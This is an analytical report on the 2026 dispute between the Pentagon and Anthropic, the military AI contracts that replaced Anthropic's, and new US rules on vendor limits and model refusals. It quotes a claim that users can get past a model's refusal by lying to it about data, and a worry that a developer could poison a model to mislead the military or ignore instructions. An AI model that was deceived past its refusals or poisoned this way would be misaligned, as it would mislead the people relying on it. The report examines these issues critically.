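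In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He wrote that the company had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. He cited its contract terms and press statements, which are undisputed. He also accused it of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and of questioning the use of Claude during active military operations. Anthropic disputes both accusations.

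The claim about an approval role goes back to the missile question of December 2025. In February 2026, Semafor published two versions of Amodei's answer in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), and more accounts followed.

| Who gave the account | Under oath? | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, to Semafor | No | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
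| People familiar with Anthropic's view, to Semafor | No | Anthropic offered an exception for missile defence |
| Michael, declaration of March 24 | Yes | The Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line |
| Heck, declaration | Yes | Nobody at Anthropic ever said it wanted an approval role |
| Michael, podcast, August | No | It could work something out for drone swarms; for a hypersonic missile, "call me" |

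An Anthropic spokesman called it "patently false" that Amodei had told officials to ask permission to intercept missiles. Heck's denial, which AIChief quotes, covers every Anthropic employee, so part of it presumably rests on what her colleagues told her. Michael said on the podcast that about 20 people were in the room for his exchange, but the court cited no statement from any of them supporting his version. He was also not a neutral witness, since he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival, according to financial disclosures that the Guardian and ProPublica reported.

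Both versions could be partly true. If a contract banned a use but let Anthropic grant exceptions, the company would see its willingness to grant them as a concession, while an officer who needed one in a hurry would see a requirement to ask permission. Someone at Anthropic may well have said something like "call us" and meant it as reassurance.

That would still be much less than an approval role in operations, because it would have applied only to the two banned uses. Anthropic also says its drafts exempted missile defence from the ban on autonomous weapons. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. When Michael explained the accusation under oath, he cited only the offer to consider exceptions.

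A phone call would also have made less difference than the missile example implies. Anthropic could not have blocked Claude, so an officer could have broken the contract to stop a missile, and the legal dispute would have come afterwards. If Claude's training had made it refuse, Anthropic could not have fixed that in two minutes.

### The question about a military operation

Michael also alleged that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their contract clearly allowed. In a March 17 declaration, he said he meant an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for operations.

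This is almost certainly the episode that Semafor reported in February. People familiar with the matter said American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir what part Claude had played. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

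The Pentagon therefore learned of the question from someone who was already alarmed by it. The question is weak evidence of hostility. The court had no record of what the Anthropic executive said, or of whether the worry was about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Michael named nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the orders of February 27 that the company had no objection to it.

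The episode does show that a vendor can do little to check whether its policy is being followed on a classified network, beyond asking the customer or the integrator. In this case, one question to an integrator became one of the Pentagon's reasons for excluding the company, so other vendors may decide it is safer not to ask.

### Essential and a threat at the same time

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory". Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk required the Pentagon to find Claude too dangerous for its systems, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have required it to treat Claude as essential to national security. Hegseth could threaten both in one meeting as alternative forms of pressure, but doing so suggests he was choosing whichever would work rather than acting on a judgement about risk. The California court treated the threat to use the Act as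 evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. A former general also criticised the Pentagon's approach (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*).

The government responds that its dependence on Anthropic was itself the danger. Michael said the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on one vendor and needed time to bring in others. In a March interview that Fortune (2026) covered, he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled the military or ignored instructions. The America First Policy Institute argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor intends no harm.

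The two threats are less contradictory than Amodei suggested, because a supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy. Dependence on a supplier is a good reason to find more vendors, which the Pentagon did, but it does not explain why a contractor with no role in military AI should have to stop using Claude in its other business. The military then kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets, and this is hard to reconcile with a fear that the model was poisoned. The Pentagon may have had no substitute ready, but it was also still negotiating for wider use of the same model.

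Albergotti predicted that Hegseth would eventually use the Defense Production Act, but noted that Anthropic might argue in court that the law doesn't cover software. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead. Even a successful order under the Act might only have removed the two bans from the contract. If Claude had still refused some requests because of its training, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to retrain it, and would then have had to trust a model retrained by people it had coerced.

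## The contracts that replaced Anthropic's, February to December 2026

On February 27, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had reached a deal for classified systems earlier that week, and Google followed in April. All three accepted some form of the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic had refused.

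The companies kept different amounts of control over refusals. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety stack, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. The Pentagon had still not disclosed xAI's terms in July, when Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth to ask for them.

### What OpenAI's published clauses allow

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a few paragraphs of the contract, and the rest is not public. The first published sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided this is consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". These conditions give OpenAI little to enforce, because the Pentagon decides what its operations require and the published text does not name the protocols.

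The sentence on weapons is conditional too. It bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". As Warren points out in her letter, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, so the ban depends mostly on the department's own policy.

That policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, and the contract cites the version of January 25, 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying this phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The phrase does not obviously require human control. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing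 an area and a type of target, then launch a weapon that finds and hits a tank with nobody controlling the final choice.

If "human control" in the contract means that a person must approve each strike, the directive may never require it, and OpenAI's ban would cover almost nothing. If it means the same as appropriate judgement, the ban covers only what the directive already forbids. OpenAI could then claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon ignored its own policy. That right has some value, but the company's stated red line is much broader: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

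The contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. It attributes this rule to the directive, which applies only to weapons. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the rule does not cover a model that runs in a data centre and suggests targets.

For intelligence work, the February 28 text requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with several surveillance laws and directives. It bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring under even a loose constraint. It allows domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and by other laws.

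An essay in Lawfare points out that these clauses all set limits by referring to outside rules. This weakens them because the Pentagon does most of the interpreting and the government controls many of the rules.

### The additions of March 2

OpenAI's employees and the public reacted badly to the deal, and chief executive Sam Altman admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 the company published two more provisions. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

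This is the strongest part of the published contract because, since the additions, a use can break the contract even if it is lawful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, noted that the government has often maintained that it may legally buy and analyse such data in bulk.

The first provision opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it bans only surveillance the law already forbids. Under that reading, the reference to bought data would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

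The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem. Intelligence agencies may process Americans' data that they collected "incidentally", for example when an American writes to a foreigner under surveillance. The new provisions do not clearly stop the Pentagon from running such data through the model.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither provision that OpenAI published contains this promise. It may be elsewhere in the contract, or it may have been made outside the contract.

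OpenAI announced the agreement before some of its terms were settled. On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revised agreement. The next day Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The parties had set aside three months to work out the technical details. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

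OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy left existing agreements in force, so the Pentagon contract still sets the limits here.

### Cloud only, a safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on three practical arrangements as well as the contract's wording. First, it supplies its models only through the cloud, and not for "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. It argues that the Pentagon therefore cannot use the models to power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board.

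This is partly right. A weapon that depends on a distant data centre is slower than one that carries its own model, and less dependable because an enemy can jam its radio link. But while the link works, a model in the cloud could still choose a target and send its coordinates to a drone.

OpenAI also runs the safety stack itself and can update the classifiers. It says it will not give the Pentagon models that lack safety training, and that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic has nothing like this for Claude Gov. It cannot read the model's monitor, and the monitor cannot block requests.

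OpenAI has not explained how it can see enough of what happens on a classified network to verify anything. In March, heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that the government was starting to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. Amazon's general terms do not let vendors access the accounts where their models run, though its terms for government regions may differ.

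OpenAI's third arrangement may be the answer. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI does not define. The researchers might review samples of prompts, or only advise when someone reports a problem. They could not read everything thousands of analysts typed, and they need the government's permission to be there.

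OpenAI also has to exercise its discretion despite pressure from the Pentagon, which has asked it for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

### Location data, target lists and a weaker directive

Suppose an Army intelligence unit buys phone location records from a data broker and asks the model to identify which people in Ohio attended a protest. Under the February text, OpenAI would have had to argue that this was "unconstrained" monitoring or that it had no foreign intelligence purpose. The March additions plainly forbid it because the unit is deliberately tracking Americans with bought data.

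Suppose the unit buys records for a foreign port to look for arms smugglers, and some of the phones belong to American sailors. The unit isn't deliberately tracking Americans, so the contract probably allows the search. Suppose the model then flags one sailor's phone, and an analyst who knows the owner is American asks where the phone has been all month. That request looks like deliberate tracking of an American. But a classifier might receive only a device number and a list of coordinates, and it couldn't tell that the owner was American unless the analyst mentioned it.

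In a leaked memo, Amodei said the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He was not a neutral source, but if his claim is accurate, it may explain why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's wording days later. A ban on analysing bulk data would have stopped the search of the foreign port, whereas a ban on deliberately tracking Americans does not. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies terms that he had not offered Anthropic.

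In target selection, a model in the cloud could study drone video and rank 40 vehicles as likely missile launchers. An officer would approve the list, and crews would carry out the strikes. OpenAI's contract allows this because the model is not directing weapons independently. The published text would allow it even if the officer spent two seconds on each vehicle. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has warned that an operator with so little time can "collapse into a rubber-stamping function", and it wants Congress to write a "five-second rule" into law.

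If the list went straight to armed drones, the model would arguably be directing weapons by itself. Even then, the ban would apply only if some rule required human control. The Pentagon might say that the commander had exercised enough judgement by setting the area and the types of target. OpenAI might agree, since its July principles do not require a person to decide each action a weapon takes.

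The hardest case for OpenAI is a later change to Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth can revise without Congress. Amodei cited this in his memo as a reason not to count the directive as "a real constraint". OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet the current standards even if the government later relaxes them.

The published words do not support this well. The weapons sentence refers to "Department policy" without giving a date, which would normally mean the policy in force when the Pentagon acts. The only date is in the sentence on testing, apart from the years that are part of the surveillance laws' names. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The contract cites the 2023 directive, but nothing in the language OpenAI shared keeps that directive's standards in place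 if the policy changes.

OpenAI's head of national security partnerships has said that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the parties signed. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that contracts do not usually work that way. One side's intention can help to settle an unclear phrase, but OpenAI would probably have to show that the Pentagon shared it. Lawfare observes that the public cannot judge how this freezing of the law works without the full agreement, which may contain a clearer clause.

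Even a successful freeze would preserve only the 2023 wording, which refers vaguely to "appropriate levels" of judgement. Fixing the 2023 testing rule in the contract would be more useful, because OpenAI would then have grounds to object if the board that Hegseth set up in January waived it.

### "Safety theater"

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". It said other AI companies had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

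Amodei attacked this in a 1,600-word memo to his staff, which leaked within days. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his estimate that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a person will check its answer, whether the data describes Americans or foreigners, or whether somebody bought the data from a dubious source. He wrote that a user may be able to get around a refusal just by lying to the model about the data.

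He also described a classifier that Palantir had offered both companies. He thought Palantir saw Anthropic's red lines as a problem of unhappy employees and was selling a way to placate them. A person who knew OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

Amodei apologised on March 5 for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", so it is unclear how much of its technical argument he still believed. Altman responded indirectly that day and did not address that argument. He said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

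The technical argument is good when a forbidden use and a permitted use produce the same text, but weaker when the text reveals the purpose. A classifier could catch a request to list the home addresses of American journalists, for example. If OpenAI can review many requests together, it might also notice an account that keeps asking about American phone numbers.

Amodei's objection also applies to Anthropic. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The sworn evidence that the California court later accepted contradicts this and is more reliable. If OpenAI obtained what it describes, its technical safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were. Anthropic's wording on weapons was stronger, because its ban did not depend on what the law or Pentagon policy required.

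It is unclear how firmly OpenAI holds to technical safeguards elsewhere. Two weeks before the deal, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI wrote on February 28 that it had always been unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" for national security work. These accounts can both be true if Axios meant usage restrictions, or if OpenAI did not consider the safeguards it removed key.

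### What Google and the other companies accepted

Google's contract is known mainly from a report in The Information, which Reuters summarised but could not verify. In the reported text, the parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI's published clauses do not mention target selection.

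The promise is still weaker than it looks. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses an expectation, whereas "shall not" would impose a duty. The exception for human oversight seems to cover surveillance as well as weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that mass surveillance is acceptable if a suitable official supervises it. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

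Google reportedly has to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The Pentagon would then decide what the filters block, and Google would do the engineering. Adjusting the filters would not automatically change the refusals Gemini learned in training. Changing those might require a separately trained version of the model. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, Fortune reported. The company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

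On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* left out Oracle, but the company's own announcement is also dated May 1 (Oracle, 2026).

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the terms only as "lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7". The Pentagon's published levels do not include Level 7, which presumably means networks above Secret.

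The eight companies do different jobs. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that can host other vendors' models. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, which contractors such as Scale AI retrain. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model by July, and Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen it.

| Company | Known terms of use | Who appears to control refusals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
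| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons and surveillance | OpenAI, through training and the safety stack it runs | Contract excerpts and company statements |
| Google | Any lawful purpose, with a reported statement against some uses | Google trains the model; the government can ask for changes to filters | Press reports |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Any lawful purpose | Not public | Press reports and the Pentagon's announcement |
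| NVIDIA | Lawful operational use | Whoever retrains and runs the model, if the Pentagon uses NVIDIA's open weights | The Pentagon's announcement; the rest is inference |
| Reflection | Lawful operational use | Not public | The Pentagon's announcement |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Mostly the vendor of the model they host | The Pentagon's announcements; the rest is inference |

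Having several vendors weakens the limits that any one of them sets. If OpenAI's classifier blocks an analyst, or a Pentagon lawyer decides that OpenAI's contract forbids a project, the work can move to another company's model with looser terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Warren asked whether the eight companies' terms were identical and, if not, why, and requested the full text of the contracts by July 20.

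### GenAI.mil

Most military staff use these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform separate from the classified deployments. It began with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon announced on August 31 that Grok and ChatGPT were joining it (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

By May the Pentagon was reporting that 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months, sending "tens of millions of prompts" and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. The number of prompts suggests light use, since even 99 million would average about 76 per person, or less than one per working day. Warren objected that the Pentagon had offered only these counts as evidence of success, and asked how it tests the accuracy of different companies' models.

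*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports mixed accounts from officials who spoke anonymously in September. One had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another paid for Claude at home and said they could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems.

That official blamed the platform more than the models. GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox or to other software, and the official said, "I can't build agents." This seems to conflict with the Pentagon's hundreds of thousands of agents. Perhaps only some staff have the feature, or the official meant something more capable. Neither official mentioned refusals. Vincent describes the new models as "government-tuned" but does not explain who tuned them or what the tuning changed.

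### Moving classified work off Claude

The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in March, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Palantir had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software to meet Trump's six-month deadline for phasing out the model. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Developers were frustrated at losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

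A new model also has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Scientific American pointed out that operators then have to learn the model's particular faults. Someone who knows where Claude tends to make mistakes cannot assume that ChatGPT makes the same ones. Refusals presumably differ too, so a prompt that staff worded carefully for Claude might fail with its replacement.

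The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April. On September 10, two weeks after the six months ran out, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier and the remaining classified work would follow by the end of September. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests.

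Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He may well be right about speed, which is easy to measure, but his report of users' preferences is weak evidence because he had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and had held stock in xAI. Newer models would also probably beat the older versions of Claude that the Pentagon had approved before the dispute. Nobody has published a comparison of how often Claude Gov and its replacements refuse military requests.

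Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned on excluding the company. In October, former US officials urged the appeals court in Washington to reconsider its decision in the case, Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model despite the exclusion. OpenAI says the NSA is among the agencies its Pentagon agreement does not cover, so the NSA could not have switched to OpenAI's models under that contract.

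## New US government rules on vendor restrictions, 2026

While the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic contract by contract, the White House and the General Services Administration (GSA) were writing rules for all AI vendors. In March 2026 the GSA proposed that models sold to the government "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's own policies, but it dropped that sentence in June after contractors objected. Also in June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to make sure that no vendor can switch off or secretly alter a model the agencies depend on. Neither the order nor the GSA's revised text expressly requires vendors to retrain models to refuse less.

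### The October 2024 memorandum and its list of bans

The earlier rules limited what the government could do with AI. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. A framework issued with it listed uses that national security agencies could not adopt. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track or profile people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
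- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it
- remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

An analyst could therefore ask a model how a bomb dropped on a bridge would affect the houses beside it, provided the command had tested the model for that work. But the framework did not guarantee an answer, because the vendor still decided what to train the model to refuse, and the vendor's usage policy applied in addition to the government's list.

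The list overlapped only partly with Anthropic's red lines. It did not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it would not have stopped an agency from analysing purchased records on millions of Americans, as long as the agency had some reason other than their speech or beliefs.

Each agency applied the framework to itself. Its chief AI officer could waive some of the precautions required for other high-risk uses, but not the bans.

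### What the June 2026 directive repealed

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, replacing NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its list. The new bans are fewer and more general. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

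The public text has no equivalent of the old rules on biometric data, casualty estimates or nuclear weapons. Other rules still cover some of these subjects. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, for example, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due by September 3, and either could contain more specific limits.

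The White House's *Fact Sheet* justifies the repeal by saying that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The second criticism is only partly fair, since the Pentagon's reported dependence on Claude began under Biden but continued through Trump's first year back in office.

Outside groups disagreed about whether the directive loosens or tightens control. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Arms Control Association identifies several restraints, including protection against relying too heavily on "technology contractors with their own agendas". The text supports both readings, because it loosens limits on agencies and tightens them on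 vendors. EPIC has the better case on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance leaves open the legal gap that Anthropic had tried to close by contract.

### Who may alter or disable a deployed model

The passage that matters most to vendors requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves it unclear whether the exception for government approval covers all of these acts or only modification. The Fact Sheet applies it to disabling and degrading as well.

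Claude Gov already meets this test because Anthropic cannot access a model it has delivered. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the vendor whose arrangement best fits the new rule.

OpenAI's arrangement fits the directive less well, because the company says it can update its classifiers at its own discretion. An update that began blocking a class of lawful requests might well degrade or materially modify the system. The Pentagon could comply by requiring approval for each significant update, but OpenAI would then lose full discretion. Google's reported promise to adjust its filters at the government's request comes closer to what the directive requires.

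The directive does not mention refusals or usage policies. If a model declines the same questions in service that it declined in Pentagon testing, nobody has modified it. A contract clause banning some use doesn't obviously break the rule either, because it gives the vendor a legal claim but no way to switch the model off. Secretary Hegseth's January memorandum, which demands "any lawful use" terms, still governs such clauses at the Pentagon.

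Agencies could nevertheless use the directive to press for fewer refusals. The AI they adopt must be "steerable", which the directive defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. Training is the main way to do this. The directive doesn't specify whether the vendor or the agency should do the shaping. If a commercial product doesn't meet security or mission needs, agencies may use customised models or build their own.

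### Terminations, waivers and tests

Under Trump's directive, the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must, as far as the law permits, direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the directive's policies. This also applies to subcontractors, so selling through an integrator such as Palantir does not exempt a vendor.

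Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) lists this passage among the main points for contractors. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one disagreement over terms would not be enough. But agency heads make that judgement, and the directive sets out no hearing for the vendor and creates no rights a company could enforce in court.

Agency heads may also set up a process for exceptions. Each exception can last up to a year, and the agency head must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Permitted reasons include operational need, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. Such an exception would suit the National Security Agency's (NSA) reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model. The exceptions let an agency keep using a vendor but do not expressly allow that vendor to retain the ability to disable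 a model.

The agencies that use the models are responsible for testing them. The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI. Under NSM-25, vendors' main contact for voluntary testing had been the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department. Military and intelligence testers know their agencies' work better, but the public will probably see less of what they find. These testers might also count an unwanted refusal as a fault, because the directive defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure".

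Agencies had the same deadline to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. This change is the administration's answer to its problem with Anthropic, and it does not require any vendor to give up a restriction.

Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy, by September 3 and to review it every year. OpenAI's contractual ban largely depends on this directive.

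### The GSA's "must not refuse" draft

The GSA tried to address refusals directly in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It published the draft on March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of that dispute, but the clause is dated February, so the GSA may have begun it before the order.

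The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or vendor's "discretionary policies", but specified that this did not require retraining the model or changing its weights.

Suppose an immigration officer asks a chatbot bought through the GSA to identify a man's associates from purchased location records, and the request is lawful but against the vendor's policy. The contractor would be in breach if a classifier blocked the request to enforce that policy, or if the system instructions told the model to decline. But if the model declined because of its training, the contractor could argue that only retraining would fix it, and the clause did not require retraining.

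The sentence would therefore have removed fewer refusals than its wording suggests. In *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) also point out that a contractor may be unable to make a model answer. They advise contractors to keep records of government requests that models decline.

The draft would have had a greater effect on usage policies because it overrode any conflicting vendor terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* interprets this as overriding vendors' safety policies. The draft would also have made contractors responsible for companies they could not control. In Baker Botts' example, a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to vouch for a large AI vendor whose standard online terms it could not negotiate.

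A provision near the end of the draft allowed an agency and a contractor to agree to revise several paragraphs for a particular order, including the one with the licence and the ban on refusals. A vendor that an agency badly wanted might have negotiated the ban's removal, though a small reseller probably could not have.

After requests from industry, the GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of its next round of contract changes, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

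### The revised clause

The GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the agency had removed the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the work defined in the contract or order, and only the model's commercially available features and functions.

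Ramsden and Loring wrote that the ban was still in paragraph (b), but they were probably mistaken. Quotations in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) show that paragraph (b) of the June draft contains definitions.

The GSA then put the clause into effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that it can make before a formal rulemaking. The final terms do not ban refusals (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Officials may add the clause to existing contracts, and it remains in effect until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

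The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley Rein alert. A usage policy that doesn't conflict with the clause would presumably still apply, such as a vendor's ban on weapons work when an agency orders a model to summarise benefit claims.

The GSA dropped the ban, so the vendor decides what its model refuses, but an agency can still stop using a model whose refusals it dislikes. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include how often the model refuses. The government may also suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem.

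Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. Oddly for a rule that began as an attack on refusals, the clause does not list changes that make a model more cautious. An agency would be entitled to notice of such a change only if it degraded the model's performance or truthfulness.

The drafts also made it harder for vendors to check how agencies use a model. In March the GSA proposed "eyes off" handling, which restricted human review of government prompts and answers. The June draft called for automated controls to keep contractors' staff from seeing this data in normal operation, and the Coalition asked whether that banned reviews for safety or abuse. The final clause allows access for technical support, security, maintenance and similar services "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This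 probably does not let a vendor read prompts to enforce its own usage policy. A vendor might therefore be unable to detect breaches of that policy, even on an unclassified service it runs itself.

### What contractors objected to, and what the GSA changed

Contractors complained most often that the clause held them responsible for things only the vendor controls. The Coalition pointed out that an integrator cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or compel the vendor to reveal how it works. Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The GSA largely accepted this, and the duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor must still use "best efforts" to vet them.

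The June draft also required models to "be truthful" and politically neutral. The Coalition replied that every current model makes factual errors. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents smaller software companies, objected to the ban on intentionally building ideological judgements into a model, for example by choosing training data. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) points out that every developer has to choose training data intentionally. The final clause drops most of the neutrality language and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers.

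ACT had less success with its objection to secret tests. The government could judge a model by methods that the contractor would see only when it was about to lose the contract, and ACT cited the Anthropic dispute as evidence that officials might act arbitrarily. ACT accepted that publishing the exact tests would let vendors train models to pass them, so it asked for a general description instead. The GSA kept its right to test. It did not make arbitrary decisions less likely, but it reduced their cost to contractors by capping what a contractor owes for removing a model after a termination for cause at 25% of the value of the affected order.

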